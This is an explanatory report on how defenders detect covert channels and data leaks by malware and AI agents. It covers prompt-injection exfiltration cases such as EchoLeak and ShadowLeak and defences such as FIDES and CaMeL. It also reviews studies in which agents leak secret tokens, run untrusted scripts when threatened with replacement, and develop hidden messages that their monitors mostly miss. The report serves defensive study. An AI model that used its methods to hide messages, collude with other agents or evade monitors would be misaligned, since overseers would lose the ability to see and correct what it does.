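A company needs a record of its usual programs and accounts, called a baseline, to notice strange ones. CISA recommends baselines for installed software, account behaviour and network traffic, and automated checks for departures from them. It also recommends keeping detailed logs in a central place where intruders cannot alter them. Default settings rarely record enough, and some providers charge extra for the logs that matter. For cloud services, CISA wants companies to log both reading and writing, even in services they don't use, because an intruder may choose one that nobody monitors. Six months later, CISA (2024) and international partners released a separate guide to event logging, citing the growth of living off the land as one reason.

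CISA found that vulnerability scanners and similar automated tools often do things that look suspicious, and that they produce too many records for analysts to handle unless someone has labelled the records properly. It recommends defining in advance when each tool should run, which machines it should connect and which accounts it may affect. This is easy for a backup program that runs at 2 a.m. between two named servers, but harder for an agent, because it chooses which tools to use and in what order.

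CISA also warns that there is "no foolproof solution" and that a single sign is rarely enough, so defenders have to combine several.

### An unexpected program contacts the service

Monitoring software on a machine can record which program opened each network connection, so defenders can look for programs with no obvious reason to contact the service. Google's published search for the Sheets campaign finds programs other than web browsers that call particular Google Sheets functions. Microsoft's search lists every program that contacts OpenAI's developer service, with the number of connections, machines and days. An unknown program that had contacted OpenAI from one server every day for two months would deserve more attention than a well-known coding assistant on 400 laptops.

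The software company Elastic provides a ready-made rule of this kind for Windows machines, called *Connection to Commonly Abused Web Services*. It covers dozens of services, including Slack, Trello, Notion and GitHub, and raises an alert when a program that isn't on a list of known programs contacts any of them. Elastic rates these alerts as low in severity and warns that false positives are likely. The rule exempts some programs that could otherwise cause them, such as the video-calling program Zoom, the note-taking program Obsidian and the code editor Visual Studio Code, which all contact other companies' services for ordinary reasons. The rule had reached version 128, so keeping such a list up to date takes continual work.

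A narrower rule should raise fewer alarms. Elastic's *Google Calendar C2 via Script Interpreter* alerts only when a program that runs scripts contacts Google Calendar. IMDA's *APT41 Recent Activities*, an advisory from a Singaporean government agency, also recommends watching for scripts that use Google Calendar. An employee's own script for copying shifts into a calendar would set off such a rule. So would many AI agents, since the application around the model is often a script.

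### An unfamiliar account or tenant

Online services keep each customer's data in a separate area, often called a tenant. The TOUGHPROGRESS malware connected victims' machines to a familiar calendar service, but the calendars belonged to the attackers. A test for this compares the account or tenant in each request with a list of those the company and its partners use.

When malware writes to an intruder's calendar, the service records the activity under the intruder's account, and the victim's audit log has no record of it. The provider can see the activity, but the victim can see it only if a system decrypts and inspects the victim's outgoing traffic, or if software on the infected machine records the full request.

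Most unfamiliar accounts are harmless, such as an employee's personal calendar or a folder that a client has shared. But a company cannot simply exempt personal accounts, because, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, malicious insiders increasingly use both company and personal cloud storage to take data. An unfamiliar account is therefore most informative when the machine connecting to it is one that nobody uses for personal business, such as a server.

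An intruder who has stolen an employee's login can also work inside the company's own tenant, where every account is familiar. IMDA advises organisations to regularly check and replace access tokens, which let programs use an account without its password. It also advises them to revoke access for suspicious service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people.

### Regular polling

Software that is waiting for instructions has to check for them repeatedly, which is called polling. A defender can look for polling using only the times at which one program contacted one service.

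Suppose six requests to a calendar are separated by gaps of 298, 301, 300, 299 and 302 seconds. The mean gap is 300 seconds and the standard deviation is about 1.4 seconds, so the relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.5%. If a person opened the same calendar after gaps of 40, 610, 95, 1,300 and 455 seconds, the mean would be 500 seconds and the relative spread about 91%.

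People don't check a calendar every five minutes to within two seconds, so the first pattern looks automated. But an honest agent that checks for new meetings every five minutes produces the same gaps, as do email programs and file-syncing software. An investigator cannot tell from the times alone whether an agent is fetching meetings or malware is fetching commands. The test can also miss malware that varies its interval, as the program in Google's Sheets case did.

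Polling is more useful for narrowing a search. Regular requests from an unidentified program are more suspicious than either sign alone. On a machine where an agent is supposed to run, a defender can compare the time between its requests with the schedule its operator set. If the operator set the agent to check once an hour, requests every five minutes need an explanation.

### Unusual volume

Defenders can also compare how much data a program or account sends, or how many requests it makes, with its usual level. MITRE ATT&CK recommends combining this with the test for unexpected programs, to find a suspicious program that connects to a common service and then uploads an abnormal amount of data.

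Measuring traffic volume works better for detecting stolen data than for detecting orders. Mandiant saw APT1 take 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, or roughly 21 gigabytes a day. APT1 may not have used an online service, but uploads of that size to a calendar or spreadsheet would be hard to miss if anyone was measuring them. An order to an infected machine can be shorter than a meeting invitation. A machine that checks for orders every five minutes makes 288 requests a day, which could easily go unnoticed on a busy office network.

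False alarms usually come from large but legitimate jobs, such as a first backup or a move from one document service to another. These jobs are often planned, so the security team can avoid some false alarms by asking the IT department for its schedule. CISA observed that the two groups often work separately, which leaves the security team without a good idea of normal activity.

### Fingerprints and takedowns by the provider

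A provider can search all its customers' accounts, whereas each victim sees only its own machines. Once Google had fingerprints for APT41's calendars, it could find those that no victim had reported. A fingerprint might, for example, combine the format of an attacker's entries with features of the accounts that made them. The provider derives the fingerprint from a known case, so this method rarely finds the first victim. The fingerprint can also match a legitimate program that writes similar entries, or a researcher testing the malware. A false match may lead the provider to delete a customer's calendar, which is worse than wasting an hour of an analyst's time.

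In the Sheets case, Google terminated all of the attackers' cloud projects, disabled their accounts and shut off their access to Google Sheets. It notified victims and published details of infrastructure that the group had used since at least 2023. These steps cut the attackers' connection to the infected machines, but each victim still had to remove the malware. Google expects the group to try hard to rebuild its operation.

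Providers have responded much more slowly to some reports from outsiders. Yao and colleagues found 129 malicious files, posts and other items still online and reported them to 15 providers, which had removed 65 by the time of the paper. Pastebin took a day on average to respond and removed all 13 items reported to it. Google took 138 days on average and removed 11 of 42, and GitHub took 103 days and removed 1 of 27. By September 2023, the share of items removed across all providers had risen from 50% to 79.8%, according to Georgia Tech (2023). Google acted against TOUGHPROGRESS and the Sheets campaign after its own investigations, so those cases are weak evidence that it now acts faster on reports from outsiders.

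The researchers also measured how long the malware had gone unnoticed. On average, 253 days passed between an attacker creating an item and the first submission to VirusTotal of the malware that used it. This figure is rough because an attacker may create an account long before using it, which makes the delay look longer, and because the sample left out items that providers had already removed.

A provider that finds one malicious post can find others by checking the account that posted it. Starting from a single malicious post on Pastebin, Yao and colleagues found 46 more by the same user. One of these led to a second user, and Pastebin eventually removed 76 additional posts. In all four cases where the researchers saw malware move to a new account or service, the attacker used a new name but kept the content or its format the same. A fingerprint based on content can therefore still identify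 the malware after the attacker changes accounts. Yao and colleagues argue that providers should share such information so that they can also identify malware that moves to another service.

### When an authorised agent is the user

Searching for unexpected programs that contact the calendar loses most of its value when the program is an agent that the company installed. The agent is supposed to use the calendar, and the security team has probably exempted it to stop false alarms. The search can still catch an agent that has no reason to use the calendar, such as a coding agent whose sandbox suddenly contacts Google Calendar. Regular polling is no longer suspicious by itself, because the security team already knows that the agent is automated.

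Checking for unfamiliar accounts still works when an agent sends information outside the company. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared files through an outside storage account, and a list of approved accounts would have exposed this if OpenAI could have seen the account names. The same check finds nothing when agents message each other inside the company's workspace with a login the company gave them, as they did on the Artifactory boards.

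Volume remains useful if the monitor counts messages for each shared location. In the first six hours of the main board, agents posted about 26 messages each, which might look unremarkable for an agent working on a long task. But the board as a whole received more than 300 messages an hour, in a place meant for software packages, so a count for each location would have stood out much sooner than a count for each agent. Neither count would catch two agents that exchange one short note a day.

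Fingerprints work only after someone has found a first example. Nobody could have searched for the two-letter marker on the main board, for example, before agents began to use it. Malware tends to repeat its format because every copy runs the same code, but agents can choose new words or a new place each time, as OpenAI's agents did when they moved their messages from files to folder names.

Of these methods, CISA's limits for automated tools transfer best to AI agents, because they work even when an agent's behavior doesn't look unusual. An operator can specify that an agent that writes release notes runs on weekdays, reads tickets and edits one document. If it writes to a shared calendar on a Sunday, the monitor can raise an alarm without knowing what the entry means. But these limits don't catch agents that leave notes for each other in tickets they are supposed to edit.

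## Leaks through an agent's permitted tools

A support agent may be allowed to read customer records and comment on tickets. It breaks no access rule if it pastes a customer's bank details into a ticket that outside contractors can open. The audit log records an authorised read followed by an authorised comment. Access rights usually apply to one object at a time, so the service checks that the agent is allowed to open the record and write to the ticket, but not that everyone who can read the ticket is also allowed to read the record.

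Coding agents have leaked data like this on a large scale with no attacker involved. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that agents put more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, about 38 per firm. Glow found the images, which exposed customer records and unreleased features. The affected firms included Fortune 500 companies and a leading AI developer, according to *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* (Ferreira, 2026). Programmers often attach screenshots to their work, so the uploads would not have looked odd in a log, but they leaked data because anyone could open the repositories.

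### Planted instructions

Outsiders can deliberately cause a leak through indirect prompt injection, by planting instructions in an email, document or ticket that an agent will read. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. Database developers prevent a similar attack with a strict format that separates commands from data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that this defense does not work for prompts, because a prompt is ordinary language and has no such format to check.

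EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Aim Security discovered it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer one of the employee's questions, it could gather confidential material from the employee's other messages and files and send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

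The attack got past a classifier that looks for planted instructions, a filter that removes outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, and the only sign visible to the employee was something like a broken image. The data left through a Microsoft service on the approved list, so a company that recorded only the destinations of its traffic would have seen a connection to Microsoft.

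Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 according to Microsoft and 7.5 according to the US National Vulnerability Database. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial service. Researchers did the extraction, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so there are no logs from a victim to study.

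An earlier flaw in Copilot, which researchers found in February 2024, required more action from the user. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a phishing email could make Copilot fetch sensitive information from the inbox and put it in a link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon addressed a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Fixes like these block one way for data to leave, but the assistant still reads emails from strangers and may still follow instructions in them. Aim Security found another way to extract data from Copilot about six months after Microsoft's first fix.

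When an agent runs on its developer's servers, the customer may have no record of the leak. To test an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent a crafted email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The agent collected sensitive data from the inbox and sent it to a web address the researchers controlled. They reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser history or the customer's monitoring of its own machines.

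### Secrets in exchange for help

Agents may also give away a secret because it helps them finish a task. In November 2026, AE Studio, a software company that does AI safety research, reported an experiment in which coding agents could ask for help on a board. Some agents posted a secret token, which works like a password for a program. This happened in 2% of 43 runs with an ordinary board and 15% of 181 runs with a board where help came with conditions.

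This work came from a two-day hackathon, and the first figure amounts to a single run. With so few runs, the true rate on the ordinary board could be anywhere from almost zero to about 12%. The gap between the boards is still larger than chance would usually produce, if the runs were independent and used a similar mix of models. In *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the models as cheap, so stronger models may behave differently. Udinmwen also reports that agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told they would be replaced if they failed.

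The agents in AE Studio's experiment leaked tokens to get stalled tasks moving again, much as OpenAI's agents turned to each other when they were stuck. That is another reason to check stalled agents first, at least when they can write somewhere that other agents read.

Longer contact between agents seems to make leaks more likely. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month of interaction among thousands of agents on a social network. Agents violated privacy more in multi-turn exchanges than in single-turn tests. If that holds outside a simulation, a company that tests an agent with one question at a time will underestimate how much the agent leaks at work.

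### Scanning what leaves

Data-loss scanning software reads outgoing content and blocks or flags anything that looks confidential. It searches for patterns such as card numbers, for exact copies of known passwords, and for passages from protected documents. Matching patterns alone causes false alarms. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which can be calculated from the others, so a scanner can rule out most other 16-digit numbers. But about one random number in ten passes this test, so if a company's order numbers are 16 digits long, some may still be mistaken for card numbers.

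Scanning would work well against the leaks in AE Studio's experiment if the scanner could see the board, because a token is a fixed string and a company can search for exact copies of the ones it has issued. Scanning works badly on facts, because a sentence like "Her test came back positive" could reveal a diagnosis without matching any pattern. A scanner that reads only text would also have missed the 13,000 screenshots, and one on the company's own network would have missed ShadowLeak. Messages disguised as ordinary text are even harder to detect.

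When a scanner correctly finds sensitive data in a ticket, it must also check who can read the ticket to determine whether the data has leaked. For example, a customer's bank details belong in a billing ticket that only billing staff can open, but not in one that contractors can open. The scanner therefore needs an up-to-date list of who can read each ticket, and that list changes whenever someone shares the ticket.

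### Decoy secrets

A company can also plant decoy secrets, such as a login that opens nothing or a link that no employee has a reason to visit, and get an alert when anyone uses one. Security teams often call these decoys canary tokens. False alarms should be rare, although an honest agent that tries every login it finds while fixing a fault could set one off.

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos tested AI services by sending them about two million prompts, each with unique web links and decoy logins. Outsiders opened some of the links and used decoy logins for Amazon's cloud service, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported evidence that intruders had broken into providers and that some companies selling access to models through marketplaces had looked at customers' prompts without permission.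 Whatever an agent reads through a tool becomes part of a prompt, so a secret can leak through the model's provider even if the agent never writes it anywhere.

Each decoy login was unique, so when one was used, Dragos could tell which prompt it had come from. A company could do the same with its online services by putting a different decoy in each shared folder. Decoys can also reveal leaks that never cross the company's network. If an attack like ShadowLeak took a decoy link from an inbox, the company would find out when the attacker opened the link.

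But a decoy reveals a leak only when someone uses it, which may be weeks later or never. The decoy also has to be among the data taken. The EchoLeak attack made Copilot look for the most sensitive material it could reach, so it might well have taken a decoy that looked like an administrator's password. An agent that passes one real sales figure to another agent would not take the decoy.

### Labels and checks before each tool call

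Information-flow control addresses the mismatch between who may read the data and who can read the place where an agent puts it. The program around the model labels everything the agent reads, carries those labels over to whatever the agent produces, and checks them before running a tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

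One label lists who may read the data. The program allows the agent's call only if everyone who can read the place it would write to is on that list. When the agent draws on two sources, the label on the result lists only the people who may read both.

In the support example, billing and support staff may read the customer record, so *S* = {billing, support}. The ticket's existing comments have *S* = {support, contractors}. A new comment based on both gets *S* = {support}. But contractors can open the ticket too, so *R* = {support, contractors}, and the program blocks the call.

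Rewording the bank details would make no difference, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on what it writes. The program would therefore also refuse a harmless comment such as "Refund issued" once the record was in the agent's prompt. A scanner would avoid this kind of false alarm.

The other label records whether the data came from a trusted source. Under a typical policy, the program refuses any consequential call, such as a payment, that untrusted text may have influenced. If one email from a stranger enters the prompt, the agent can make few consequential calls after that. Costa and colleagues point out that the check on readers does not stop prompt injection by itself, although it limits what an injected instruction can leak.

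FIDES gets round much of the restriction by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if any of three new emails requests one:

1. The program stores the emails and gives the planning model only a name for each stored item.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and answers whether one of them asks for a meeting. The program accepts only yes or no.
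3. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and the guests, and the program stores those too.
4. The planning model calls the calendar tool with the name of the stored details, which it has never seen.

A malicious email can still make the second model give a wrong answer or a wrong date, but it cannot give the planning model a new instruction, because only a yes or no gets through. That single bit is of little use to an attacker who wants to take over the agent. It could still be a serious leak of confidential data, since Schroeder de Witt argues that one bit can reveal a diagnosis.

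### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to test FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with accompanying prompt-injection attacks. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded some cases that AgentDojo counted as successes. In some of those cases the checks had blocked the attack, and in others the agent had done something the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link.

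The percentages below are tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also has the checks on. A company that now runs agents without checks would care more about the fall in task completion from 84.3% to 50.0%. The policy is meant to stop some of the lost tasks, such as several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. Others failed because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items or made needless calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead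 of 41%.

A second system, CaMeL, separates the work more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted data. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the policies before each tool call. The plan can contain branches, but an agent that finds something unexpected partway through cannot add a step.

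*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent shares out among four specialists. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss therefore seems to be shrinking as models improve, but it is still large for a company that relies on agents to complete tasks.

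### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when agents work together. They built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. All three ran CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and neither of the first two agents followed it. But the coordinator included the instruction with the summary in its request to the third agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so in addition to sending the Slack message, it emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

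The researchers then ran 949 attacks on each of the five models. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% succeeded, ranging from none for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. With CaMeL on each agent, 0.2% succeeded, and all of those crossed from one agent to another in the same way. GPT-5.5's result may reflect the weakness of the attacks more than the strength of the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods beat every leading model at least some of the time.

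Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every request between agents separate slots for instructions and data. The program rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it, and its task completion rate was only 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL's on average, or 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

These tests measured whether an outsider could take control of the agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not turn on any rules about where data could go, so the results don't show how well CaMeL would stop an agent from mistakenly putting a customer's details in the wrong ticket. FIDES does check where data goes, but it depends on correct labels, so an agent can publish an internal screenshot that nobody has marked as internal. Even with correct labels, an observer may learn something from which tools an agent calls and in what order, and FIDES does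 not cover clues from timing or message size.

Multi-CaMeL also assumes that agents communicate only when one calls another and gets an answer. Agents that share a ticket tracker post comments for whoever reads them next, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave such systems to future work. They suggest that a record of where data came from should travel with it. A ticket tracker would then have to store that record with each comment. The account name on the comment is a poor substitute, because agents may post through an engineer's account.

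Checks on who may read data do little to stop two agents from coordinating inside one company, because both are usually allowed to read the ticket where one leaves a note for the other. The company could label all comments by agents as untrusted, which would keep other agents from taking consequential actions based on those comments. But many companies connect agents to a ticket tracker so that one agent's update can prompt the next agent to act.

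## Hidden messages in text and the limits of statistical tests

Steganalysis looks for messages disguised as ordinary text by checking whether the text differs statistically from what the agent would otherwise have written. The monitor doesn't need to decode the messages, so this method can work on schemes nobody has seen before. But the accuracy of any such test has a mathematical limit, which is low when the hidden messages are short.

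### Measuring the difference between two kinds of text

A monitor that examines a comment is choosing between two hypotheses. The first is that the comment comes from the innocent distribution *P*, which gives the probability of each comment the agent might write when it has nothing to hide. The second is that it comes from *Q*, the distribution of comments the agent writes when they carry a hidden message. The monitor can detect hidden messages only if *P* and *Q* differ.

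Relative entropy measures how much they differ:

D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

For each possible comment *x*, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the comment is under *P* than under *Q*, then averages these logarithms over innocent comments. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

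Suppose a monitor records only whether each comment is longer than 20 words. Half of an agent's innocent comments are that long, but hiding messages happens to raise the share to 55%. The relative entropy between these two distributions is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.005 nats.

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed defining the security of a hidden channel by this quantity. In the form Ghanem uses, a method of hiding messages is ε-secure if D(*P*‖*Q*) ≤ ε, and perfectly secure if ε is zero. Cachin's criterion applies to an overseer who only reads the text, and does not measure whether a message would survive if the overseer changed the text, as Simmons's warden could.

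### A ceiling on every test

Cachin's measure limits every possible test, however sophisticated. The proof takes three steps:

1. A test amounts to a set of texts that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the probability of that set under *P*, and its true-positive rate is the probability of the same set under *Q*.
2. The two rates therefore cannot differ by more than the largest gap between *P* and *Q* on any set of texts, which statisticians call the total variation distance.
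3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, puts that distance at no more than the square root of half the relative entropy.

So the true-positive rate is at most the false-positive rate plus √(D/2). With a false-positive rate of 1% and a relative entropy D of 0.005, a test of a single comment can catch at most 1% + √0.0025, or 6%, of the comments that carry messages.

Relative entropy adds up over independent records, which helps the defender. Over 100 independent comments of the same kind it comes to 0.5, and the ceiling rises to 1% + √0.25, or 51%. The best test may fall far short of that ceiling. In the example, a monitor with a single comment can do no better than flag 2% of the long ones at random, which flags 1% of innocent comments and 1.1% of those with messages. With more comments, the best test counts the long ones and raises an alarm if there are too many.

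| Comments tested together | Relative entropy | Ceiling at 1% false positives | Best test of comment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 51% | about 9% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 100% | about 37% |
| 1,300 | 6.5 | 100% | about 90% |

With about 400 or more comments, the ceiling no longer rules out any detection rate, but the monitor needs about 1,300 to catch nine cases in ten. A busy coding agent might write that many in a few weeks. An agent that hides a message in one comment a month would never produce enough data for the monitor.

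To add up evidence in this way, the monitor has to know which comments came from the same agent. A shared login like the one at OpenAI would mix different agents' comments and weaken any signal. Ghanem suggests keeping a summary of each agent's behavior under a stable identifier, so that the test can use evidence from earlier sessions. The monitor also loses evidence if it sees only some of the comments. If it sees a random quarter of the 100 comments, the ceiling falls from 51% to 26%.

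### Nobody knows exactly what innocent text looks like

The ceiling holds whether or not the monitor knows the innocent distribution, but a monitor that doesn't know it will usually do worse. The test in the example depends on knowing that exactly half of the agent's innocent comments are long. If a new ticket template raised that share to 55%, the test of 100 comments would flag innocent agents about 9% of the time instead of 1%. A model update or a move to another project could have the same effect, and changes like these are common in office text.

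Collecting a sample of innocent text doesn't fully solve this. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, because someone has to identify which samples are free of hidden messages before the test exists. Normal text also varies between models. OpenAI's o3, for instance, sometimes reasoned in strange wording, and it is unclear whether that was a harmless effect of training or an attempt at encoding.

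Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what the text does for its reader instead. A hidden message should help an agent that can decode it more than an equally capable agent that can't. The auditor gives both agents the same task, with and without the text, and compares how much each one improves. The share of the benefit that only the intended reader gets is

1 − (outsider's improvement / intended reader's improvement).

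The test used models that had learned to track coin flips using private code words. The share was 0.92 when the outsider had none of the code words, 0.29 when it had half of them, and about zero when the outsider was the same model as the reader.

This test can detect a hidden message even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, but the auditor has to replay the text to the receiving agent in a safe environment. A company can do that with its own agents but not with a supplier's. The test also misses messages that have no effect until later, such as a note that matters only next month. Finally, the auditor has to choose a task that the hidden information would help with. For example, a customer's hidden diagnosis wouldn't help the agent answer a question about delivery dates, so that question wouldn't reveal the message.

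The outsider also has to be about as capable as the intended reader. In one experiment, a weaker outsider gained more from partly encoded text than the intended reader did because it had more to learn, so the measure was negative. The measure is close to zero when anyone can read the leaked information. A model trained to summarise loan applications conveyed the applicants' nationality through its tone, but an untrained model could use the summaries just as well, so the test detected nothing hidden.

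### What models can do when told to hide a message

Motwani and colleagues found in 2024 that pairs of GPT-4 agents got information past an overseer about 26% of the time. Larger models generally did better. Without discussing it first, two copies of GPT-4 agreed on a simple way of encoding messages in about 56% of attempts, and on a complex one in about 16%. But GPT-4 could not carry out the encryption that the strongest methods need, and the researchers concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk for the time being.

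Work by Mathew and colleagues the same year was more concerning, because the hidden communication came out of training. They put models under pressure to collude while an overseer watched or rewrote their messages, and neither measure reliably stopped the models from communicating. But according to *NEST* (Karpov, 2026), when OpenAI's o1 colluded, it tended to drop hints in readable text instead of truly hiding a message. The largest message that Mathew and colleagues got a model to hide on request held about 4.6 bits, enough to pick one option out of 24.

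Karpov tested 34 models on two separate abilities. In the easier task, a model received a short sequence of numbers and had to hide it in the answer to an unrelated question, such as when to drink coffee. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it encoded 92% of them correctly and got the whole sequence right in 54% of trials, but it never got a whole 16-digit sequence right. Scores rose with each successive Claude Opus model, although some newer models, including GPT-5.2, often refused the task.

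Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the monitor. It was told to look for hidden content but not which method the writer had used. It missed at least 88% of the encoded answers from each of three leading models, and about 99% when Opus 4.5 hid single-digit numbers. Asking a capable model whether a comment looks suspicious may therefore give a company very little protection against short messages.

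The harder task was to solve a problem secretly while appearing to answer a different question. Karpov tested five models in 18 combinations of model and problem type. The success rate was zero in most combinations and never exceeded 11%, because the models usually either failed to solve the secret problem or got caught. So these models could pass on a short message they already had but could not do much hidden thinking. Karpov only prompted the models, without training them for the task, and switched off their separate internal reasoning, so their failures are weaker evidence about their abilities than their successes are.

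Tests like these can also underestimate a model's ability to hide messages because they usually count a message as sent only if a second model decodes it. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) checked 7,200 responses from three smaller models with a program that was given the message in advance. In 168 cases, the message was in the text but the second model had failed to decode it. In 706 responses, the program found the message in a pattern that the instructions had not specified. When it checked 1,500 responses for unrelated messages, it found none, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidence.

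The models also differed widely as readers. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered the hidden messages from 157 of 158 texts, nearly all of which it had written. From the same texts, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A monitor that uses a different model from the agents it watches may therefore miss messages that the agents read easily. Using the same model would be a sensible precaution, but it would not guarantee an accurate reading. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original message for 44 of them, apparently guessing the likely word instead of reading the altered one.

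### Agents that learn to understand each other

In all of these capability tests, researchers asked for a hidden message or trained models under conditions that rewarded one. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to office work. One agent worked for a security provider and wrote updates about an incident. The other worked for a customer and had to decide which of four network connections to block. Only the provider's agent knew which connection was malicious, and it was told to keep that confidential and to summarise a public report that didn't contain the answer. A monitor checked every update against the report. After each of 60 rounds, both agents learned whether the customer had blocked the right connection.

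Nobody gave the agents a code or suggested that they invent one. The table shows how often the customer's agent made the correct final choice, averaged over ten games for each model. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Model writing the updates | Correct choices | Correct without memory of earlier rounds | Updates the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
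| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Sol also played the customer and the monitor in every game. The monitor blocked some of Sonnet's updates, which explains Sonnet's low score, because blocked updates counted as wrong answers. But the monitor approved every final update from the two models that leaked the most.

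Dineen and colleagues checked that the wording carried the secret. When they replaced an update with one written for a different connection, the customer's agent chose the other connection in all 160 trials. Without its memory of earlier rounds, the same agent did little better than chance. By Anwar and colleagues' measure, about 98% of the benefit of Sol's updates was available only to a reader that remembered the earlier exchanges. The monitor saw each update alone, so it lacked the earlier exchanges, as an outsider would.

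The provider could have run a better test than the monitor did, because it knows which connection was malicious in each round. It could group the updates by connection and check whether the wording differs between groups. There is some evidence for this from a simpler version of the game, in which the agents chose among ready-made sentences. Using the true answers and the final messages, Dineen and colleagues decoded messages from round four more accurately than the receiving agent had at the time. In the incident game, the public report was the same whichever connection was malicious, so an honest agent would have had no reason to vary its wording with the secret. Real confidential facts usually affect what an agent can properly say in public, so innocent differences would be harder to rule out.

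The game also rewarded the leak, since both agents scored when the customer blocked the right connection. Many companies unintentionally create similar incentives, for example by judging two agents on whether a shared incident gets resolved. But most don't have the same two agents repeat nearly the same exchange 60 times with an immediate result, and less repetitive work with delayed results would probably slow the learning.

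### Rewriting messages before delivery

If a monitor can't detect which comments carry hidden messages, it can have a separate model paraphrase every comment before anyone reads it. Changing the words while keeping the meaning can destroy even a message that no statistical test would find.

*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) compared rewriting every response with rewriting only those flagged by a detector. The study hid messages in 104 responses from two small open models, using several methods. For a method that hid only one to four bits per response, rewriting every response destroyed 103 of the 104 messages. Rewriting only flagged responses stopped one message when the detector's threshold was set to flag 1 of 104 clean responses.

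The detector had an AUROC of 0.90 across all the methods together, but only 0.73 for the short messages alone. At the strict threshold, it flagged exactly as many short messages as clean responses. It did much better on a method that carried far more data, with an AUROC of 0.99, but still caught only 51 of 104. The theory predicts this pattern, since a longer message usually changes the text more.

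A more sensitive threshold stopped 72 of the 104 short messages but also rewrote 35 of the 104 clean responses. An operator who accepts that much rewriting might as well consider rewriting everything, which takes more computing but does not depend on the detector. Dimgba and Williams also varied the rewriting at random so that a sender could not predict it, but found no clear advantage. A third way of hiding messages used invisible formatting characters. Deleting those characters, which any company can do at little expense, stopped all 104 messages without changing the visible text.

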